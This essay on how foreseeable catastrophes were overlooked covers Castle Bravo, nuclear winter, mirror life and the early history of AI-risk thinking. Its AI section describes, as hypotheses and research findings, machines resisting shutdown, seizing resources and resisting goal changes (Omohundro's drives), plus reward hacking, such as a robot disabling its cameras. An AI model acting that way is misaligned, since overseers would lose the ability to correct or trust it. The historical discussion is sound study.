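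Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised a different doubt in March 1946, before the first underwater bomb test. He feared that the bomb might ignite the sea, and wrote to Bethe, "Even the best human intellect has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in unexplored territory. The sea did not ignite, but he was right that a calculation covers only the reactions that somebody has thought to include.

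### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion is still the largest the United States has produced.

The extra energy began with tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium much more readily than deuterium fuses with itself. Konopinski had pointed out its value at the Berkeley meeting. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so the designers arranged for the bomb to make its own. They used a solid fuel of deuterium and lithium, in which neutrons from the explosion split the lighter kind of lithium, lithium-6:

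⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

Here n is a neutron, ⁴He is helium and ³H is tritium. Only about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a fast neutron, like those that fusion releases, can break up lithium-7 too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This makes more tritium and also releases a neutron. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more uranium in the bomb's casing. Fission in the casing supplied about two-thirds of the yield and most of the fallout.

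The designers knew that the bomb contained lithium-7, but they took its contribution to be zero because the group that had measured lithium's reactions had apparently used a technique that missed this reaction. In one respect they were in a worse position than Ruth, because she knew that her figure was an estimate, while a zero in a calculation tends to be overlooked. Crutzen's remark about bad measurements applies here too.

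A reasonable search would have found the error. Physicists could already fire fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory and look for tritium. They could also have assumed the worst wherever knowledge was poor, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did for nitrogen. They would then have calculated the yield as if all the lithium produced tritium, and prepared for a much larger explosion. They also had a reason to look, since they would have been delighted to get more energy from cheaper fuel.

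### The people downwind

The explosion threw up pulverised coral, which fell as radioactive ash on Rongelap, an atoll more than 150 kilometres to the east. There were 64 people there, 18 more from the same community on neighbouring Ailinginae, 157 on Utirik and 28 American servicemen on Rongerik. The Americans evacuated their own men the next day and the people of Rongelap the day after. Many of the islanders had burns and lost their hair, and some later developed thyroid tumours. Within a week the Americans had organised a secret medical study of the islanders, Project 4.1. The Rongelap community went home in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared contamination. In 2021 nobody lived on the atoll.

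The ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the Daigo Fukuryū Maru, or Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 crew members developed acute radiation sickness. The chief radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

The mistake about lithium explains the yield, but it is a poor excuse for what happened on Rongelap. Fallout was already a known danger. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a Los Alamos report from March of that year, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air of the whole planet. In 1946 the US Navy had temporarily moved the people of Rongelap away for two tests of about 23 kilotons each. In 1954 the authorities left the islanders at home for a test expected to be more than 200 times as powerful as either. Hours before it, forecasters reported that the wind at some altitudes was blowing towards Rongelap, but the commanders went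 ahead.

A 6-megaton explosion in that wind would also have endangered the islanders, and moving them would have protected them from either bomb, much as a watchman in Edinburgh would have prevented both the burns and the explosion. The fishermen are a harder case. They were outside the area that the Americans had closed to shipping, which the Americans greatly enlarged after the test. The mistaken yield mattered much more for them, so blame for their injuries depends on whether somebody should have checked the lithium.

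### Smoke

By the mid-1960s the United States had about 30,000 nuclear warheads, but nobody had yet worked out what would happen to sunlight if a few thousand of them set cities on fire.

In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks argued in the Swedish journal *Ambio* that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil could darken much of the northern hemisphere for weeks. The following year Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the resulting cooling, which they called nuclear winter. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, the land cooled to between −15 and −25°C, whatever the season.

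Several pieces of the idea were much older. In April 1945 two theorists at Los Alamos warned Oppenheimer that hot air rising from a bomb might cause rain. In 1966 a study for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, mentioned that large fires might alter local weather. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences compared dust from nuclear explosions to the dust from a large volcano, but paid more attention to ozone. Photographs of Hamburg and Hiroshima had shown that burning cities produce enormous columns of smoke. People knew the parts but had not put them together, just as Tom had not connected hillsides with his pipeline.

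Around 1980, scientists from other fields became involved. The editor of *Ambio* asked Crutzen for an article on nuclear war and the atmosphere, and Crutzen expected to write mainly about ozone. But he had recently been measuring the smoke from burning forests in Brazil, so he was used to thinking of fire as a source of gases and particles. Members of Turco's team studied planetary atmospheres and knew that a dust storm on Mars in 1971 had warmed the air and cooled the ground. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sun.

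The basic calculation is short. Suppose that a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, a figure that recent modellers use for a war between the United States and Russia. Spread evenly over the earth, that is about 0.29 grams above each square metre. A gram of fine soot absorbs about as much light as an opaque sheet of 5 square metres, so with the sun overhead the share of direct sunlight that gets through is

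e^(−0.29 × 5) ≈ 0.23

A physicist in 1950 could have calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot would block three-quarters of the sunlight. Finding the resulting temperature would have been much harder without a climate model, but the loss of sunlight is alarming enough. The physicist would not have had the figure of 150 million tonnes, though, because hardly anyone had tried to estimate how much soot a nuclear war would make.

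Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) offers a good explanation of why nuclear winter went unforeseen for so long. American war planners worked out detailed methods for predicting blast damage but for decades left fire out of their estimates, largely because they thought it too unpredictable. This is a more serious failing than any of Midgley's over CFCs, because planners had a duty to find out what their weapons would do, and burning cities was one of the most obvious effects. If a nuclear war had taken place in 1965, it would have been fair to blame the governments involved for the cold caused by the smoke as well as for the bombs. There was no war, so they were lucky that their negligence did no such harm.

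### How the estimates stand

Later models made the first forecasts look too severe. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, and found cooling closer to autumn than to winter. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues modelled a full war again with modern climate models. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, describes their work as a replay of the 1983 study with current arsenals. They found that 150 million tonnes of soot would bring summer temperatures below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after such a war could kill more than five billion people.

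The dispute is mainly about how much soot fires would make and how high it would rise. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years. Researchers at Los Alamos calculated in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would send up far less soot than other scientists had assumed. Evidence on the other side includes satellite observations, cited by Schiff, of Canadian forest fires in 2017. The dark smoke absorbed sunlight and warmed the air around it, which rose and carried the smoke into the stratosphere.

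An expert committee reviewed this research at the request of Congress for the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), but did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than countries now have, and proposed new scenarios with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and with a single one. It also found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the harvest, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would react. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that scientists remain divided.

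Nuclear winter is now a recognized risk, but its severity is still very uncertain. As with the tsunami estimate at Fukushima, that uncertainty does not justify treating the effect as zero, as planners effectively did before 1982.

### How a catastrophe becomes thinkable

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces a similar development over a much longer period in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020). People have always told stories about the end of the world, but he argues that nobody could conceive of permanent human extinction until a few centuries ago. Ancient philosophers thought that whatever nature loses returns in time. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but he expected the world to form again. Even after astronomers accepted that planets can be destroyed, most people assumed that other planets had inhabitants much like us.

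In *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), Moynihan credits the change to geology, the study of populations and probability theory. Fossils showed that species had vanished, and by 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23. Once people began to count humanity as one population, they could ask whether it might die out too. Probability allowed them to reason about events that had never happened, and in 1773 Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the earth.

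Moynihan's history also suggests that people can lose the habit of asking about catastrophes. In the 1830s scientists turned against explaining the earth's past by sudden catastrophes, and he thinks this held up research into large cataclysms for more than a century, until the Alvarezes' asteroid hypothesis helped bring such explanations back. That may be part of why scientists did not identify nuclear winter until the 1980s, though volcanoes had remained a respectable subject throughout.

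Lalande and Teller both had something they could calculate, so they had a way to begin and colleagues could check the result. Calculation can also narrow people's attention. American planners left out fire partly because they could calculate blast, and the Bravo designers used a precise method that wrongly set one quantity to zero. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* (2024) quotes the physicist Michael Wiescher on a similar gap in the work on nitrogen. The bomb's neutrons turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, which spread through every living thing. LA-602 did cover neutrons hitting nitrogen, but only as a possible source of heat.

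Comparisons with other fields suggested risks that the weapons calculations left out. Teller's worry came from the study of stars, and the idea of nuclear winter came from research on forest fires, Martian dust and the extinction of the dinosaurs. A government that employed thousands of weapons scientists but did not ask a few atmospheric scientists to review its war plans is easier to blame than a single weapons designer who knew nothing about Martian dust.

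In all these cases it also mattered whether someone had the job of asking about the risk. Oppenheimer had theorists who could examine Teller's worry. A journal editor asked Crutzen to think about the atmosphere after a war, which no general had asked him to do. NASA took on tracking asteroids in the 1990s, more than two centuries after Lalande's calculation. Nobody at Bikini seems to have had the job of questioning what everyone believed about lithium-7, or of speaking for the people of Rongelap.

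## Mirror life: a danger described years before biologists acted on it

The designers of Castle Bravo learned of their mistake from the explosion. Biologists have had a better chance to recognize the danger of mirror life beforehand, because nobody has yet made these organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Chemists pointed out a danger in 1992, but in 2019 a group of biologists won public money to work towards a mirror cell. Many of them decided only in 2023 or 2024 that nobody should make one.

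### Left-handed and right-handed life

Many molecules come in two versions that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Both have the same atoms in the same order, but you cannot rotate one to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed amino acids.

A mirror bacterium would have the same parts as an ordinary one, but with every handed molecule reversed. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that it could live as well as an ordinary bacterium but could never evolve from one. Evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's handed molecules at once, so somebody would have to build a mirror bacterium.

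The danger is that other organisms might be unable to kill mirror bacteria. The viruses that routinely kill ordinary bacteria reproduce by getting the bacterium to read their genes, which a mirror bacterium could not do. James Smith, one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he was almost completely sure of this. He was less sure about amoebae and similar predators, which swallow bacteria. He thinks most would get little nourishment from mirror bacteria and might at first evolve to avoid them.

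Immune systems are the greater worry. In people and most other animals, the first line of defence includes receptors that recognise molecules common to many bacteria. These receptors are shaped to fit molecules of one handedness, so mirror-image versions would fit badly or not at all. The immunologist Timothy Hand saw no problem when he heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). Then he realised that the body has to detect an invader with these receptors before it can make antibodies. Smith compares the result to a rare disorder in which the receptors do not work properly and about 30 per cent of patients die before the age of two.

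Smith's first question was what a mirror bacterium would eat. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary bacteria can grow on these alone. Mirror bacteria also would not have to crowd out all other bacteria for people to inhale many of them. A person breathes in about a million bacteria a day, so if 1 per cent were mirror bacteria, that would be 10,000 a day.

Nobody can test this on a real mirror bacterium without making one, and the argument has gaps. Plants rely more than animals on physical barriers, which would work against mirror and ordinary bacteria alike. Zebrafish have ten times as many of one type of receptor as humans, and nobody knows what most of those receptors recognise. White blood cells will swallow many kinds of foreign particle, and some of the chemicals they kill with have no handedness. Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is uncertain,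 and write that they cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, which is a weaker claim than predicting them.

### From a remark to a technical report

Louis Pasteur, who discovered that molecules can be left- or right-handed, speculated about mirror life in 1860, according to Salon (2025). The danger came up much later, when chemists could make large mirror molecules. In 1992 Stephen Kent's team reported a mirror version of an enzyme from HIV. Chemists at Purdue University briefly remarked in response that mirror organisms that escaped from a laboratory would be immune to any attack by normal life.

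In 2010 the magazine Wired brought the danger to a much larger audience. As Ornes summarises the story, a mirror microbe that could photosynthesise might obliterate life as we know it. Such a microbe would live on sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals, so it would easily find food. Smith takes the idea seriously but thinks this kind of harm would unfold slowly, and he worries more about infection.

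Work towards mirror cells continued. In 2016 researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing made a mirror version of an enzyme that copies DNA. The Harvard geneticist George Church called it a milestone and hoped to make a whole mirror cell one day, according to *Mirror-image enzyme copies looking-glass DNA* (Nature News, 2016). In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. The foundation awarded a first grant to explore the technology that year, as Ornes reports. Public funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

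Meanwhile Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Someone there suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose research included the question. Esvelt came to suspect that nobody had examined the danger properly. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the problem to ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. None could dismiss it, and he recalls that each found something new in it.

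Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then gathered a group to try to refute the hypothesis. It came to include people who had wanted to build mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who had attended the Virginia meeting. On 12 December 2024 the group published a 38-author article in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report.

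### Described, argued, taken up

Three dates matter for blame in a case like this: when someone first describes the danger, when someone argues for it in enough technical detail for experts to check, and when the people developing the technology start to address it. Chemists described the danger of mirror life in 1992, and the detailed argument appeared in December 2024. The researchers working toward mirror life started to address the danger in 2023 and 2024, before the argument was published, because some of them were helping to write it.

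The gap between describing a danger and taking it seriously can be much shorter. Molina and Rowland described the danger to the ozone layer and argued that it was real in a single 1974 paper, though DuPont did not announce its phase-out of CFCs for nearly fourteen years. Teller and his colleagues were designing the atomic bomb, so when one of them thought it might ignite the air, they took up the question immediately.

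Describing a danger takes little effort, and most of the dangers people fear from new technology never materialize. A remark like the one from Purdue therefore gives builders a reason to check, but hardly a reason to stop. Once a detailed argument is in print, anyone who continues the work is obliged to answer it. After the builders have begun to discuss the danger themselves, they can no longer claim to be unaware of it, and critics can judge their decisions as they would judge Ruth's estimate for the hillside.

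### The years between

Mirror bacteria have harmed nobody, so the worst anyone can be guilty of is failing to search for the danger. No disaster has biased our judgement of that failure, although we still have the advantage of hindsight in knowing which question to ask.

The Purdue chemists and Wired did their part by stating the danger publicly. The biologists also have a fair excuse for most of the period. Relman says the argument was almost solely theoretical twenty years ago, and it is hard to see why anyone should have studied the escape of an organism that nobody knew how to begin making.

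By February 2019 that excuse was much weaker, because people were asking for money to begin. The participants also knew the fact that should have prompted the question, since one benefit they hoped for was drugs that would not provoke the immune system. A synthetic biologist writing in Brewminate lists the ability to evade predators and immune systems among the features that attracted "researchers like me" to mirror life. The same ability that may make a drug a good medicine could make a bacterium deadly. Similarly, the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the ozone layer.

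Glass has said that nobody made the connection because chemists did not know how far biologists had got with building cells, biologists did not know how large a mirror molecule chemists could make, and the meeting included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. But an immunologist or other expert consulted in 2019 might easily have given sincere reassurance. Hand's first reaction in 2024 was that mirror bacteria were nothing to worry about, and Adamala and colleagues write that most of them doubted at first that such bacteria could pose major risks.

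A reasonable search would have had to go further, with several specialists examining the idea closely and trying to refute it. The National Science Foundation was the obvious body to request one before it funded the work. Its failure to do so seems a real fault, but a small one, because the grant paid for early steps towards something at least a decade away, and somebody did request a search while there was still time.

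It is harder to accuse the biologists of affected ignorance. They had something to gain by not asking about the risks, but when Relman and others put the case to them, they gave up an ambition that some had held for years. Smith says that everyone who had said they wanted to make mirror life now wants nobody to make it. Adamala told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself, and embarrassment seems about the right response.

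Esvelt and Relman had the outline of the argument nearly three years before the full version appeared. They had good reasons to wait, since they were trying to prove themselves wrong and a public alarm might have given ideas to somebody who wanted to do harm. But keeping a danger quiet also makes it harder for others to find, and people who do so can hardly blame outsiders for not knowing about it. For example, a LessWrong user called gcm describes a story in which a mirror organism turns the earth to ice, and says its author deleted it at the request of a biosecurity expert at Open Philanthropy.

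### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues recommended banning research aimed at making mirror bacteria and denying it funding. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or proteins that could be used to build a cell. They proposed no new restrictions on smaller projects, such as making mirror molecules for medicine.

Many scientists and institutions soon took a similar position. According to the Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement of agreement, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Germany's biological safety commission warned of serious risks but wanted applied research on mirror molecules to continue. Scientists met in Manchester in 2025 to discuss the ethics and safety of such work, and Nautilus reported that the US National Academies would meet later that month to consider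 how to govern it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks.

Existing rules might not catch such an organism. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that synthetic cells fit badly into oversight based on particular organisms and genetic sequences, and that regulators should look more at what a system can do. A mirror copy of a harmless bacterium would have the same genetic sequence as the original, so a list of dangerous sequences would not include it.

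Some biologists think the danger is exaggerated. Andy Ellington, of the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon or be a threat if they do, and places them at "position 382" on his list of possible harms to humanity. Other sceptics note that certain sugars already exist in both mirror-image forms, even in microbes that cause disease, and that the immune system can recognise both. They want experiments with mirror molecules to reduce the uncertainty. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously tried to refute the worst case, and that the remaining uncertainty is mainly about which bacterium would be the most dangerous.

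Esvelt's reply seems too confident, given the gaps in the argument, but the sceptics' doubts are a poor reason to make a mirror bacterium. As at Fukushima, a precaution needs less evidence when it requires little sacrifice, and not making mirror bacteria requires very little. Researchers once thought of mirror cells as factories for mirror molecules, but according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), advances in chemical synthesis have made the cells unnecessary for that purpose. Szostak names the technical challenge as the other motive for making them.

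The case against wider limits is stronger. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and objects to treating the molecules as if they were organisms. He and Adamala disagree most about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. She would stop short of making a mirror ribosome because she thinks the path from there to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. He thinks it is worth developing because it might make useful medicines more efficiently than chemists can. A ban could therefore hold back useful medicines, so its supporters need good evidence that the remaining steps to a mirror cell are easy.

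Adamala's own laboratory has provided evidence on both sides. In July 2026 her team announced SpudCell, a cell of ordinary handedness that they built from non-living ingredients and that can grow and divide. They call it the first synthetic cell to complete a full life cycle. But *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* (Youmshajekian, 2026) reports that it breaks down after five generations and needs a great deal of outside help. The ribosome may be the reason. Zhu can fairly say that a self-sustaining cell is hard to build even from ordinary parts, though he cannot assume the gap will stay as wide as it was in 2019.

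*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Smith warns that estimates like this do not really account for AI speeding up the work. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass says he can picture a future drug company promising that its mirror life will be completely safe because it cannot escape. Adamala and colleagues reject such promises because accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories and built-in safeguards can fail. If such a company went ahead and was wrong, it could not claim that it had never considered the risk.

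## Artificial intelligence, 1951 to 2023: when its builders could have conceived of catastrophe

People warned about intelligent machines long before anyone could build one. Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would become humanity's masters, and in 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told a radio audience that machines might one day think better than people. An AI researcher who says the danger never occurred to him may still be telling the truth, because "the danger" covers at least five ideas that writers arrived at over a century and a half.

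### Machines in charge

Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, made his prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the new theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines, arguing that human choice does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. He concluded that we would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected no revolt and thought the machines would treat us kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them, but he still recommended destroying every one of them. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, because the letter also compares a bump on a tobacco pipe to a rudimentary organ.

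Turing applied the idea to a technology that existed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he said that even if we could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by turning off their power "at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and expected that machines would then take control. He described humans losing their rank but did not say that anyone would be hurt.

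American readers had seen similar fears in print by then. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) quoted mathematicians and computer scientists who worried that robots might go insane or help a dictator rule the world.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worried about machines that obey. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he wrote an essay on the coming machine age for The New York Times, which did not print it at the time (Markoff, 2013). By 1952 he was fairly calm and described the dangers of the machine as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

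A program that played checkers (draughts) helped to change Wiener's mind. It improved by studying its past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of practice it could beat the man who had programmed it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed on 6 May 1960, Wiener (1960) argued that such machines were both effective and dangerous. A machine that learns changes its own strategy, so its designer loses track of why it acts as it does. It also works faster than people can follow. Being able to switch it off is then no use, because nobody knows that it needs switching off until too late. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

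In Wiener's examples, machines cause disasters without malice and with little intelligence. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because, by the time he finds out what is happening, he has six months' worth of bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that has learned from war games when to launch nuclear weapons wins by the games' scoring but destroys the country it was defending. Wiener closed by telling scientists that they must "exert the full strength of our imagination" to work out where their new powers might lead, which is as plain a statement of a duty to search as any in this history.

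Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will and that, except in rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

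Samuel had thought about the future at least as hard as his critics. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a Fortune article, reports that Samuel expected machines to program other machines, and even to design and build more powerful ones. But he thought people would first have to show them how, which would require a better understanding of intelligence, so people would stay on top. His own program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, not through any insight he lacked. This was a strong argument in 1960, because almost every working program was a list of instructions that a person had written out in detail.

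Samuel's argument answers Butler and Turing better than it answers Wiener. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do, but the owner gave it the wrong instructions. Samuel could have replied that a programmer who understands a task well enough to write the instructions will notice a mistake in them, but Wiener argued that with a fast learning machine the mistake shows up only in the results.

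Samuel's premise that people must understand what they build also had a gap, which the British statistician I. J. Good had pointed out in a lecture at IBM's own research laboratory in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959), who had broken codes with Turing during the war, remarked that it may be possible "to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it". His subject was the Perceptron, a device by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt whose adjustable connections imitated nerve cells. Rosenblatt wanted it to learn to tell patterns apart without anyone defining them first. Today's AI systems descend from this approach.

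Samuel admitted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people. He put the chance of building one at about the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate by others that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But he also gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to

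10¹⁰ × $0.05 + 10¹² × $0.01 ≈ $10.5 billion

That is about 100 million times less. Nobody in 1964 knew how to wire such a machine at any price, so the conclusion may have been right for the time. Still, a reader could have checked the arithmetic by hand and seen that one of the reassuring numbers was wrong.

Two years after the exchange, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Twenty years without a disaster is some evidence for that view, but Wiener's warning concerned machines that learn, act quickly and cannot be called back, and by 1981 hardly anyone had given such a machine anything important to do. Joseph Shea had similarly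 relied on the good record of earlier spacecraft.

Wiener does not sound paranoid in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, a few weeks before he died. He called the idea of robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machines. He feared "intellectual laziness".

Samuel did consider whether machines could be dangerous. He had good reasons to think the machines of his day were harmless, but weaker reasons to rule out danger in principle.

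### The last invention

Wiener's bottle factory is a disaster for its owner, and the machines in his warning get better only at the tasks people give them. Good saw that a machine might also improve machines. The usual citation is his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention anyone needs to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell us how to control it.

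Good had the idea six years earlier, in the printed version of his IBM lecture. He wrote that an "explosion" would occur once machines could design better machines, and that it might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Anyone who read that 1959 report, printed by Samuel's employer, could have found runaway improvement, human extinction and the importance of the machines' goal in a single passage. John von Neumann had come close in 1949, in a passage that Open Philanthropy reproduces. He reasoned that simple automata can make only simpler ones, but that above a certain complexity the process might become "explosive", with each machine building a more complex successor.

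Good also reported that in 1962 B. V. Bowden, a British computer expert, said on television that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that whoever could build such a machine could probably, at double the cost, build one far cleverer than any man. He concluded that "highly intelligent people can overlook" the intelligence explosion. Neither Bowden nor Samuel thought there was anything to worry about. Samuel had considered machines that design more powerful machines and argued that people would remain in charge, but on Good's account Bowden had not thought of such machines.

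Good was not frightened at first. He opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he valued one at a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain". In 1970 he proposed an association to study the consequences, but nothing came of it. In autobiographical notes from 1998, he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

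### Why a chess player might resist being switched off

Good's argument doesn't explain why a clever machine would harm anyone. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and later condensed it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to keep itself from being turned off, because it can't play once it is off. It should also try to get more resources, since they would help it play better, resist anyone who wants to change its goal, and copy itself if copies mean more chess. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. These aims are subsidiary intentions in Samuel's sense, except that no programmer has thought of them.

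The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He added that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise.

Omohundro expected people to see a problem and start solving it. Instead, some members of his audiences stood up and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence, and others told him that he was treating machines as people or that his reasoning applied only to evolved creatures. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a philosophical research project in Utrecht, made a more careful objection. It argued that a chess program searches only among positions and moves that its programmers have defined, and that its goal means nothing outside them, so preventing someone from pulling the plug is not a move it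 can consider.

This objection is correct about chess programs, and it was correct about nearly every AI system in use in 2008. It fails when a system's moves include running commands on a computer or sending messages to people, because those moves can affect whether things are switched on or off. Engineers can therefore use the objection to identify which step would make Omohundro's argument apply to their own systems.

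Sceptics also pointed out that nobody knew how to get from existing machine learning to superintelligence. According to *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, machine learning at the time mostly meant adjusting the weights in a statistical model, and the leap from that to superintelligence was easy to mystify. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2019 Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, which machines have not gone through.

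LeCun and Zador's argument rebuts Hollywood's version of the risk but not Omohundro's, which involves a machine whose only goal is to play chess. Ng's point about timing was the sceptics' strongest. People who try to make a technology safe decades before it exists may well waste their effort on the wrong design.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, removed the timing objection for part of the problem. It describes five ways in which ordinary machine learning can cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as the running example. If the robot is rewarded for moving boxes quickly, it may knock over a vase. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may shut off its cameras. It may also try something dangerous while learning, misbehave in a building unlike the ones it trained in, or do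 sloppy work that goes unnoticed because people cannot check everything it does. The paper sets extinction aside and suggests experiments that a graduate student could run.

This was much the same worry as Wiener's bottle factory, fifty-six years later, in a form that builders could test. They could have tested it earlier. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

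### What the builders did with the warnings

The profession first took up the question formally in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on long-term futures. Its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. They reviewed Good's idea and reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control. They also recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

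That was a fair answer on the evidence of 2009, and the recommendation was good. But the panel did not show how wrong its opinion would have to be before the conclusion failed. Nobody could calculate a safety factor for AI as the physicists had for igniting the atmosphere, though the panel could at least have asked what would follow if the sceptics were probably but not certainly right.

A survey soon made a rough version possible. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom questioned several groups of experts, including the hundred most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 answered. The median respondent among them gave a 10 per cent chance that by 2024 machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. If such machines came, the 29 put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, an existential catastrophe, at 8 per cent on average. Multiplying the two gives

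0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008

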